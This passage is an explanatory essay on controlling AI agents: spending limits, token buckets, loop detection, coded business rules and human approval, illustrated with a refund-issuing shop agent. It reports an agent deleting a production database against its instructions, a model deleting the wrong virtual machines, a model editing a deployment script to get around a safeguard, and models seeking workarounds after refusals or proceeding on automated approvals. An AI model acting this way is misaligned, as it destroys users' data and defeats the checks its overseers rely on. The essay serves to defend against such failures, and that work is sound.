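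The most detailed case of runaway spending involves an accounting agent at a financial-services company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the account to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) also covered the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The agent was correcting discrepancies in a ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live business transactions. Churchill stresses that no attacker was involved.

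Those calls cost an average of about $3.33 each. If they were evenly spaced, a $1,000 spending limit would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, in just over a minute. An alert to a manager would probably have been too slow, which is why Churchill wants a limit that stops the agent rather than a dashboard that reports the cost afterwards.

Smaller overspends turn up in many projects. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source agent projects, each with a quoted GitHub report. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

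### How a token bucket works

A token bucket is a common way to limit how fast calls can go through. These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of text a model writes. The shop gives its refund tool a bucket that holds at most five tokens, starts full and gains one a minute. Each refund uses up a token, and the harness refuses a refund when the bucket has none left:

```
tokens = min(5, tokens + minutes_since_last_check)
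if tokens >= 1:
    tokens = tokens - 1
    send the refund
else:
    refuse the refund
```

The harness has to run these lines as one step, or two refunds could use the same token.

In any period of t minutes, at most 5 + t refunds can go through, because the bucket starts with no more than five tokens and gains at most t more. A quiet morning doesn't build up a large allowance for the afternoon, because a full bucket stops filling. The capacity therefore limits how many refunds can go out at once, and the refill rate limits the long-run pace.

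The table shows how much a faulty agent could pay out if it tried a new $40 refund every five seconds from the start of the day. In the first hour, up to 65 refunds would pass, for a total of $2,600. A daily budget of $1,000 would stop the agent after 25 refunds.

| Limit | After 1 minute | After 20 minutes | After 1 hour | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $9,600 | $28,800 | $691,200 |
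| Token bucket | $240 | $1,000 | $2,600 | $57,800 |
| $1,000 daily budget | $480 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | $240 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The bucket alone gives little protection against a fault that nobody notices overnight. The budget caps the loss, but without the bucket the agent would spend it all in about two minutes. With both, a manager who gets an alert after the fifth refund has 20 minutes to act before the agent reaches $1,000.

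A budget also needs a clear reset time. If a $1,000 budget resets at midnight, an agent can spend $1,000 just before and another $1,000 just after. A budget over the previous 24 hours avoids this, but the shop has to record the time of each refund instead of keeping one running total.

### What a limit counts

Limits differ in what they count, and each kind has a gap.

| The limit counts | It can stop | It misses |
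|---|---|---|
| Calls | An agent that looks up order 1001 a thousand times | One command that deletes 48,000 files |
| Records changed | That command, if the tool counts the files first | A loop that only reads |
| Money | The 26th refund of $40 in a day | Deletions and emails, which cost almost nothing |
| Failures | An agent that keeps calling a broken tool | 500 goodwill refunds that all succeed |

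The shop also has to decide whose calls to add together. A limit of three refunds a month per customer would catch an agent that keeps paying the same person, but not one that pays 500 people once each. A limit per agent would catch the second fault, unless the harness starts a new agent with its own limit for every conversation. In that case only a limit for the whole shop would work, but one faulty agent could then use it up and block refunds everywhere.

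Using several limits together solves much of this. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that controls access to language models from several vendors. It keeps a separate spending counter for each person, model and period, tracks applications and workflows separately, and can also limit calls per minute. The gateway blocks a request as soon as any limit is reached. For broader budgets, such as one for all of a vendor's models, it adds up the detailed counters. If the shop records the agent, customer, order and amount for every refund, it can calculate the totals it needs in the same way.

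### Ten agents and one budget

If ten support agents each have a $1,000 daily budget, together they can pay out $10,000 a day. The limits work as designed, but a manager might mistake $1,000 for the shop's daily maximum. If each agent instead has its own token bucket, the ten can issue 650 refunds in the first hour, worth $26,000.

Sharing one budget fixes this only if the agents can't spend the same money at the same time. Suppose the shop has paid out $960 of its $1,000 budget for today. Two agents check the total, both find $40 left, and both send a $40 refund, which brings the total to $1,040. Ten agents doing the same could overspend by $360. This is another case of a fact changing between check and use, and here the fact is how much of the budget is left.

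Khan tested this with agents that shared a budget for model use. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with a counter that only one agent could update at a time. Khan's library for the programming language Rust also prevented overspending, and nobody has to remember the lock because a program with the mistake won't compile. For single agents, a four-line counter did as well as the library. A shop could enforce its limit with one conditional write that adds $40 to the day's total only if the result is at most $1,000.

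*Agent libOS* (2026) handles agents that start other agents. It counts each call against the allowance of the agent that made it and of every agent above it, so a manager agent can't increase its allowance by handing work to helpers. It can also reserve the most a call might use before sending it, then replace that figure with the actual amount. If the outcome is unclear and no better figure is available, it counts the maximum. A $40 refund with a lost reply therefore still counts as $40, which is the safe assumption until the shop has checked with the payment service.

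Small payments can add up in a similar way. Suppose any refund above $50 needs a manager's approval. An agent that pays $49 twenty times has spent $980 without approval and is still within the $1,000 budget. The agent may not be trying to avoid the rule. If a customer returns three $40 items on three different days, each refund is below the threshold, although a single $120 refund for all three would have gone to a manager. If the shop wants a manager to look at every customer who gets back more than $50, it has to apply the threshold to each customer's total over a period, such as 30 days.

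### Step limits and circuit breakers

Most agent frameworks let developers limit how many steps an agent may take, and they stop the agent when it reaches the limit. The setting is called max_iterations in LangChain, max_turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK and the recursion limit in LangGraph.

A developer may leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place. Suppose the refund agent is limited to ten turns per attempt, but a second agent reviews its work and restarts it whenever the result looks wrong, with no limit on the number of attempts.

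Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops without a firm limit. Their software traced the paths by which an agent's output could send it back to an earlier step, then checked whether each path had such a limit. It flagged 74 problems, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

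When the model returns nothing usable, one sample assistant from NVIDIA adds the request "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on retries. If the model keeps returning nothing usable, the program keeps sending longer, more expensive prompts.

Those 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total, but this is weak evidence of how often agents get stuck. Hou and colleagues found code that could loop forever, rather than agents that did. Their software also looks only for loops that are visible in the code, so it can't detect an agent that keeps rereading the same page because it has misunderstood the task.

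A circuit breaker stops calls after a sign of trouble, usually a run of failures. For example, the harness could block all refunds for ten minutes after five have failed within a minute, then let one through as a test. If that refund succeeds, refunds resume as normal. If it fails, the harness waits another ten minutes. A timeout should count as a failure.

At the financial-services company, a breaker on the formatting tool would have blocked that tool after a few failures. The agent might still have kept paying for other calls while looking for a workaround, so the company also needed a spending limit. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests this kind of breaker alongside a limit of 10, 15 or 30 total tool calls. Its cost breaker blocks later calls once spending passes a threshold. Another check looks for a sudden increase in prompt length, which can reveal a loop before it shows up in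 the bill.

Tight limits will also stop legitimate work. An agent that checks an order, a return, a payment and a shop policy, then asks the customer to confirm, could use most of a ten-call limit before it issues a refund. If something goes wrong along the way, it may have no calls left to find out what happened.

### Detecting a loop

A loop detector tries to recognise a stuck agent before it reaches its step limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple version, which computes a hash of each tool call and its arguments. It reports a loop if the same hash appears twice among recent calls:

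hash(action i) = hash(action j), with i < j and j − i ≤ W

Here i and j are positions in the sequence of calls, and W is the number of previous calls the detector checks. If W is at least 2, the rule catches an agent that alternates between two calls as well as one that repeats a single call. A less sensitive version triggers only once the same call has appeared k times.

A detector that compares hashes of tool calls will miss a repeated refund if the agent rewords the reason, because the new wording changes the hash. An idempotency key made from the arguments has the same weakness. The detector can also stop legitimate work, because an agent that checks every few minutes whether the warehouse has scanned a parcel makes the same call each time.

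The guide's other method is to check for progress and treat the agent as stuck if its state hasn't changed for k steps. This handles reworded calls better, as long as "state" means something relevant to the task. If the detector counts every new refund as a change, it won't flag an agent that keeps refunding the same order. For refunds, a better measure is the number of customer requests the agent has resolved.

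Once the harness has found a loop, it can stop the agent or alert the model to the repetition. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic data analyses with open models, takes the second approach. When an agent keeps repeating a tool call, the software prompts it to write a summary instead. This happened 14 times in six sessions. The agent stopped repeating itself after 12 of these prompts, and after the other two it continued until it reached the limit on calls.

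That is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but 14 cases are few, and some of those agents might have stopped without the reminder. A further test used two artificial models, one written to stop when told and one written to ignore the message. The first stopped and the second continued to the limit, which showed only that the mechanism works. The reminder failed in two real cases, which is a good reason to keep a firm limit as a backup.

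### Large errors, busy days and refused calls

A limit on totals may not stop one large error. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal budgets for agents, acknowledges that a budget can't prevent a single call from costing too much and can only block the calls after it. This is a problem for model use because nobody knows exactly how much text a model will write until it has finished. Khan's library estimates the cost of calls in advance, but its default setting reserves four to six times their actual cost. The estimate isn't reliable for reasoning models, which can produce hidden text that is billed beyond the usual output limit.

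Refunds are easier, because the amount is in the call. If an agent confuses cents with dollars and tries to refund $4,000, the harness can check that amount against the $1,000 budget before sending the money. A wrong $900 refund would still pass if it were the first that day, so the shop also needs a refund limit for each order. For deletions, the tool can count the matching files first and refuse if there are more than, say, 100.

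Another objection is that a limit blocks legitimate peaks in demand. How often this happens depends on the margin between the limit and average demand. If customers ask for refunds independently, a shop that averages 10 requests a day will exceed a limit of 25 on about one day in 56,000. A shop that averages 15 will exceed it about twice a year. Real customers don't act independently, because a faulty product or a courier strike affects hundreds of them at once.

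The 500 late parcels were such a peak. Every customer had a real claim, and the shop might well have decided to refund them all or to offer vouchers instead. With a limit, a manager makes that choice after $1,000 in refunds instead of $20,000. While the manager decides, the harness should queue further refunds rather than discard them, and recheck their preconditions when it releases them. For returned goods, the shop can also tie the limit to the number of parcels the warehouse has scanned in, so that 200 refunds after a recall don't trigger it if 200 parcels have arrived.

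A refusal may also make an agent try again. Khan found a case of "rate-limit amplification" in one project, and the small models in Zheng and colleagues' tests often retried blocked actions when the error message was vague. A retry can't move money if the harness enforces the limit, but it still adds to model usage, and a hundred agents that all retry when the budget resets can overload the payment service. The message should tell the agent what to do next, such as "Daily refund budget reached. Tell the customer that a colleague will finish this refund." After two or three refusals, the harness can end the task and pass it to a person.

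An agent that looks for a way around the limit is more worrying. After the limit blocks a refund, the agent might use another tool to send the customer a $40 gift card, which a budget for refunds alone would not count. The shop should have a single budget that covers all tools that give customers money or credit.

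## Business rules and human approval

A daily budget limits how much money an agent can pay out, but it doesn't show whether the shop owes a particular customer a refund. That depends on business rules, which are an organisation's own conditions on an action, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. A refund can have valid arguments, up-to-date facts and its own idempotency key and still break one of these rules.

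### Three refund rules

Three of the shop's rules might look like this, written as conditions that must hold before issue_refund runs:

```
A. refunded(order) + amount_cents <= paid(order)
B. refunded(order) + amount_cents <= received(order)
C. amount_cents <= 5000 or approved(order, amount_cents)
```

Here refunded(order) is the total the shop has already refunded on the order, paid(order) is what the customer paid, and received(order) is the combined price of the items the warehouse has scanned in. The last condition, approved, is true only if a manager has agreed to a refund of exactly that amount on that order.

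Rule A is weak protection against double refunds. On the $120 order, it allows the $40 refund three times and blocks only the fourth attempt, which would bring the total to $160. By then the customer has all her money back and still has the $80 item. The table shows what each rule would do on its own.

| Refund the agent tries | Refunded so far | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $40 | $0 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
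| Second $40 | $40 | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Third $40 | $80 | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Fourth $40 | $120 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A single $80 refund | $0 | Allows | Blocks | Asks a manager |

Rule B does much better because it compares the refund with what the customer returned. But it also blocks every refund that the shop offers as an apology, and any refund for a parcel lost in the post, which the warehouse will never scan. The shop could use rule B for returns and keep rule A as a limit on all other refunds.

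Rules A and B depend on earlier refunds, so the shop has to check both rules and record the new refund in one step, as with any precondition guard.

### Where a rule can live

The easiest way to set a rule is to write it in the agent's prompt, for example "Never refund more than the price of the returned items." A rule in the prompt can also cover matters of judgement. But the model has to apply it correctly on every call, and if it doesn't, the refund still goes through.

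A guard between the agent and the tool runs on every call the agent makes to that tool and can look up the order independently. It covers only the calls that pass through it, so it misses refunds issued by a cashier or by a second agent with a different harness.

Rule A should apply to both cashiers and agents, so the natural place for it is in the service, where it covers everyone who uses the service. An outside payment company knows what the customer paid but not what the warehouse scanned, so to enforce rule B, the shop needs its own refund service that checks the order before calling the payment company.

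The agent must not be able to edit a coded rule, wherever it is stored, because a rule the agent can rewrite offers little more protection than a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its newest models, describes a user who asked the model to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard in the deployment script allowed releases only from the main version. GPT-6 Astra added an exception to the script and then tried to deploy the changes.

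### How models do with rules in words

The τ-bench family of tests measures how well agents follow a policy written in everyday language. The agent has to fulfil a customer's request while keeping to the policy, and another language model plays the customer (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026). The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. τ²-Bench adds 114 telecom tasks, in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

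To score each task, the designers list the database writes that a correct solution makes. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The score also depends on what the agent told the customer. If the correct refund is $40, an agent that refunds $80 or issues the $40 refund twice leaves the database in the wrong state and fails.

As the late address changes showed, an agent can break the policy and still leave the database in the correct state. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) looks for such breaches systematically, with software that uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each conversation against them. The software found at least one broken rule in 48 of the 58 studied τ²-Bench conversations for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received full marks.

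Most of o4-mini's breaches were trivial, so a count of broken rules means little unless the rules are sorted by importance. Across all of its conversations, 449 of 723 breaches consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In another eleven, the agent did a sum itself when it should have used a calculator tool, and in the example that Sharma and colleagues give ($248 plus $259), its answer was right. More worrying are the seven instances in which o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was.

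All of those models are old. The FORGE tests used newer ones, and at most one in nine retail runs contained a call that the guard flagged as breaking the written policy. Some of those calls would have done no harm.

The *τ-bench* family of tests leaves out cases where a sensible employee could decide either way, which matters for refunds. *τ-bench* (2024) describes its instructions to each simulated customer as guaranteeing only one possible outcome under the policy. A program couldn't mark the tasks otherwise, but this limits the test to rules with definite answers, which are also the easiest to put into code.

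### Success eight times out of eight

An average success rate hides how consistent an agent is. *τ-bench* therefore uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If eight customers made the same request, the agent would have about a 57% chance of failing at least one of them.

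A less strict measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent and k = 8, it is above 99.99%. This measure suits a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit refunds, because a shop can't issue eight and keep only the correct one.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. The testers then average the estimates over all the tasks.

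The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. For an agent that averages 90%, pass^8 can therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%. The difference matters because the shop can send the tenth kind of request to its staff, but it can't do much about random failures.

Both measures also give every failure the same score. An agent that unnecessarily transfers a customer to a colleague gets zero, as does one that refunds the wrong order.

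### Deletions that nobody asked for

A written rule also failed, with much higher stakes, when an AI agent from Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database. PocketOS makes software mainly for car rental firms, and its founder, Jeremy Crane, described the case on X in April 2026. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the chaos lasted 30 hours and that the company has since recovered its data.

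The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into a credential problem and began fixing it without being asked. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Most of this account comes from Crane, but nobody seems to dispute that the database was deleted.

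The instruction covered exactly this situation, so I doubt better wording would have helped. If the hosting service had required a person to confirm the deletion of a production database, it would have stopped the command, whatever the agent had concluded about the credential.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a smaller case from inside the company. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. A simple rule that the machine in the call must be on the user's list would have prevented this.

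OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but described the absolute rates as low. In a test reported in the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools and used a monitoring model to look for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitoring model flagged 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%) and 34 for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%). The flags also cover behaviour such as switching off monitoring, so only some of them are for deletions.

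In a separate test, OpenAI placed its models in simulated offices with email, browsers and sales software. The tasks deliberately included ambiguous instructions and easily confused records, but each had a safe solution. The models did the tasks with and without a written confirmation policy listing the actions that need the user's approval first.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
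|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but did not eliminate them. Even the newer model made an unauthorised payment in 4.3% of cases when given the policy.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.98 out of 1 on an earlier test of whether models ask before making financial transactions. A shop's rate could be lower than in either test, because few refund requests are designed to mislead.

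### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Their opening example concerns a bank transfer, and rule C would look much the same:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_over_50_dollars
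enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Here the rule pauses the agent until a person decides. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it has violated and let it plan again. Each condition is a short Python function, so it could look up an order's earlier refunds, as rules A and B require. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds on average.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out many dangerous instructions, including 68.75% of those in the property-damage category, such as pouring water on a laptop. With twelve handwritten rules, it carried out none of them, but its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

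In a second test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions and wrote a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs for inspection. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. In ordinary work, where most programs are safe, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the robot, about 96% of the actions these rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of all dangerous actions. The model turned a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

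### Progent: blocked unless a rule allows it

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule explicitly allows. For the returned item, the policy might allow issue_refund only when order_id is "1001" and amount_cents is at most 4000. If one rule forbids a call and another allows it, Progent blocks it.

Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program, called an SMT solver, can then prove whether the new version allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise the change takes effect at once. In one set of tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

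The results concern attacks rather than agents' own mistakes. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test. The main results measure wrongly blocked calls only indirectly, through the agents' success on ordinary tasks, which stayed about the same.

Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so it can cap a single refund at $40 but can't add up earlier refunds unless something rewrites the policy after each one. It also enforces its policy consistently, but a model writes that policy. If the model mistakes the $80 item for the returned one, Progent will allow an $80 refund every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make errors in handwritten policies too.

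### Do important rules belong in code?

The case for putting important rules in code rests on four premises:

1. Models sometimes break rules that they have in writing.
2. At high volume, rare breaches become regular ones.
3. Code gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts.
4. The rule can be stated in facts that the code can see.

The first is true of every model in the tests above, though much less so of the newest. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in the simulated offices, with or without the policy. That is encouraging, but one test can't rule out that the model takes a destructive action once in several thousand tasks.

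If an agent breaks a refund rule in one conversation in 1,000, a shop with 10,000 conversations about refunds a month should expect about ten breaches. Whether that matters depends on what they cost. Ten wrong refunds of $40 come to $400 a month, which may be less than a programmer would charge to write and maintain code that enforces the rule. A single deleted database could cost far more.

The third premise is right, but code also repeats its mistakes. Suppose someone types 500000 cents instead of 5000 in rule C. Every refund up to $5,000 will then skip the manager until somebody notices. A model that reads "ask a manager about anything over $50" might sometimes make a mistake, but it's unlikely to make the same one on every call.

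The fourth premise causes the most trouble, as a goodwill refund shows. Suppose the shop's policy is to offer up to $40 when it has let a customer down badly, and a birthday cake arrives one day late, after the party. The code can check the delivery date, the price and the customer's earlier refunds, but it has no record of the party, which is mentioned only in the customer's message.

The shop could replace "let down badly" with something measurable, such as a delivery at least five days late. But the customer with the cake would then get nothing, while someone who was on holiday and never noticed the delay would qualify. The shop could instead add a serious_fault argument and have the code require it to be true. But the agent fills in that argument, so the model would still make the decision, even though the rule appears to be enforced in code. A version guard has the same weakness if the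 model supplies the version number, because the guard then depends on the model copying the number correctly.

The code can set limits within which the agent uses its judgement. It can cap a goodwill refund at $40, allow one per customer every three months and apply rule A to the total. The agent then decides whether the problem with the cake warrants an apology, and if it decides badly the shop loses at most $40. The argument therefore holds for limits on amounts, counts and permissions, but not for the part of a policy that depends on what people meant or how they were affected. A shop that forces that part into code will get a different policy from the one it wanted.

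### When a rule costs more than it saves

The opposing case is that rigid rules become a bad bargain as models improve. A coded rule pays for itself when

b × L > w × C

where b is the share of calls that are wrong and that the rule stops, L is the loss that each would have caused, w is the share of calls that are right but that the rule also stops, and C is the cost of each of those mistaken blocks.

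Suppose a refund rule wrongly stops 2% of calls and each mistaken block costs $5 in staff time. The rule then costs 10 cents per call. If the agent would otherwise wrongly pay out $40 in 1% of calls, the rule saves 40 cents per call and is well worth having. If a better model makes that mistake in only 0.1% of calls, the same rule saves 4 cents per call, which is less than it costs.

The office tests support this argument. GPT-6 Astra had fewer unwanted outcomes without the confirmation policy (3.4%) than GPT-5.6 Sol had with it (8.0%), and adding the policy lowered Astra's rate only to 3.0%. The policy is a written instruction, and a rule enforced in code would have been harder to break. Still, a shop that wrote strict rules for last year's agent may now be annoying customers for little benefit.

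One weakness of the argument is that L varies enormously. If a deletion would cost $100,000, the same rule breaks even when it prevents one deletion in a million calls. No test comes close to showing that any model is that reliable.

Newer models aren't better at everything. OpenAI gave earlier models cautionary instructions to stop them overwriting users' data, then trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without those instructions. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the share of tasks done correctly and without overwriting stayed at 0.44. A business that drops a rule because one model no longer needs it may have to restore it for the next one.

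I would keep coded rules wherever a mistake would be large or hard to reverse, and treat the other rules as open to revision. To test whether a small rule is useful, the shop can run it for a month without blocking anything and have someone review the refunds it would have stopped.

### Approval as a rule

Rule C adds a manager's approval to the conditions that must hold before the refund runs. This also helps with facts that code can't check, since a manager can read the message about the birthday cake. But people are slow and expensive, and their attention wanders, so the approval step needs careful design.

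The approval threshold determines how much work the manager has. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, 3% of them are above its $50 threshold, and each takes a manager two minutes to review. The manager then spends ten hours a month on 300 requests. If the shop lowers the threshold to $30 and 40% of refunds now need approval, the work rises to 4,000 requests and about 133 hours. A dollar threshold doesn't cover actions that move no money, such as deleting a database. For tools that take such actions, the shop should require approval for anything it can't undo.

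A manager asked to approve issue_refund(order_id="1001", amount_cents=8000, reason="item returned") would see nothing obviously wrong. A better request would read, "Refund $80 on order 1001. Warehouse received one item, price $40. Refunded so far: $0." The manager could then easily see that the refund is twice the price of the returned item. The harness should fill in these facts from the shop's records, because a summary by the agent would probably contain the same mistake as the call.

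The approval should be a record in the shop's system that the guard looks up, not a message that the agent interprets. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking tasks, and OpenAI includes the results in the model's card. The model often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated.

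### Managers who always say yes

A manager who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row will probably not read the next one closely. If three of the month's 300 requests are wrong and the manager checks only a third of the requests carefully, the shop should expect two of the three to go through with the manager's approval. Sharma and colleagues expect the same fatigue among developers if monitoring software reports every style lapse alongside serious breaches.

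OpenAI also treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault in the agent. One evaluation in its GPT-5.6 card tests whether models ask for confirmation when the task is already clear and no policy requires it. Each unnecessary request makes people more likely to approve the next one without checking it.

Shi and colleagues come closest to testing habitual approval. In their main experiments, the simulated user accepted every request to widen the agent's permissions, but only 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the policies properly. Most of the protection came from rules that applied without anyone's approval, which limited the damage a careless approver could do. The shop can do the same by enforcing rule A even after a manager approves a refund. A manager who habitually says yes could then still let through an $80 refund for a $40 item,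 but never more than the $120 the customer paid.

Some companies use a second model for the first review. In OpenAI's coding product, Auto-review checks risky commands and can refuse them. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When an ordinary access error or a content restriction blocked them, however, Astra looked for a workaround in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. The harness should therefore enforce a manager's refusal even if the agent tries to get around it. If the manager turns down an $80 refund on order 1001, the harness should also reject two $40 refunds for the same return.

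### What waiting does to an approval

A request that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday, so the harness has to check the preconditions again after the manager approves it. The approval should also expire, perhaps after a day, so that nobody can use it weeks later on an order that has changed. If the shop's 30-day limit runs out over the weekend, the customer shouldn't lose her refund because of the delay, so the rule can count the days up to her request instead of up to the payment.

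A weekend's wait for a $40 refund may well do more harm than the occasional mistake, which is a good reason to let small refunds through without approval. Requiring approval makes more sense for deleting a production database. The PocketOS agent deleted one in nine seconds, so a person could have stopped it only if the command had required approval before it ran. Even an hour's wait for approval would have been short compared with the 30 hours of disruption.
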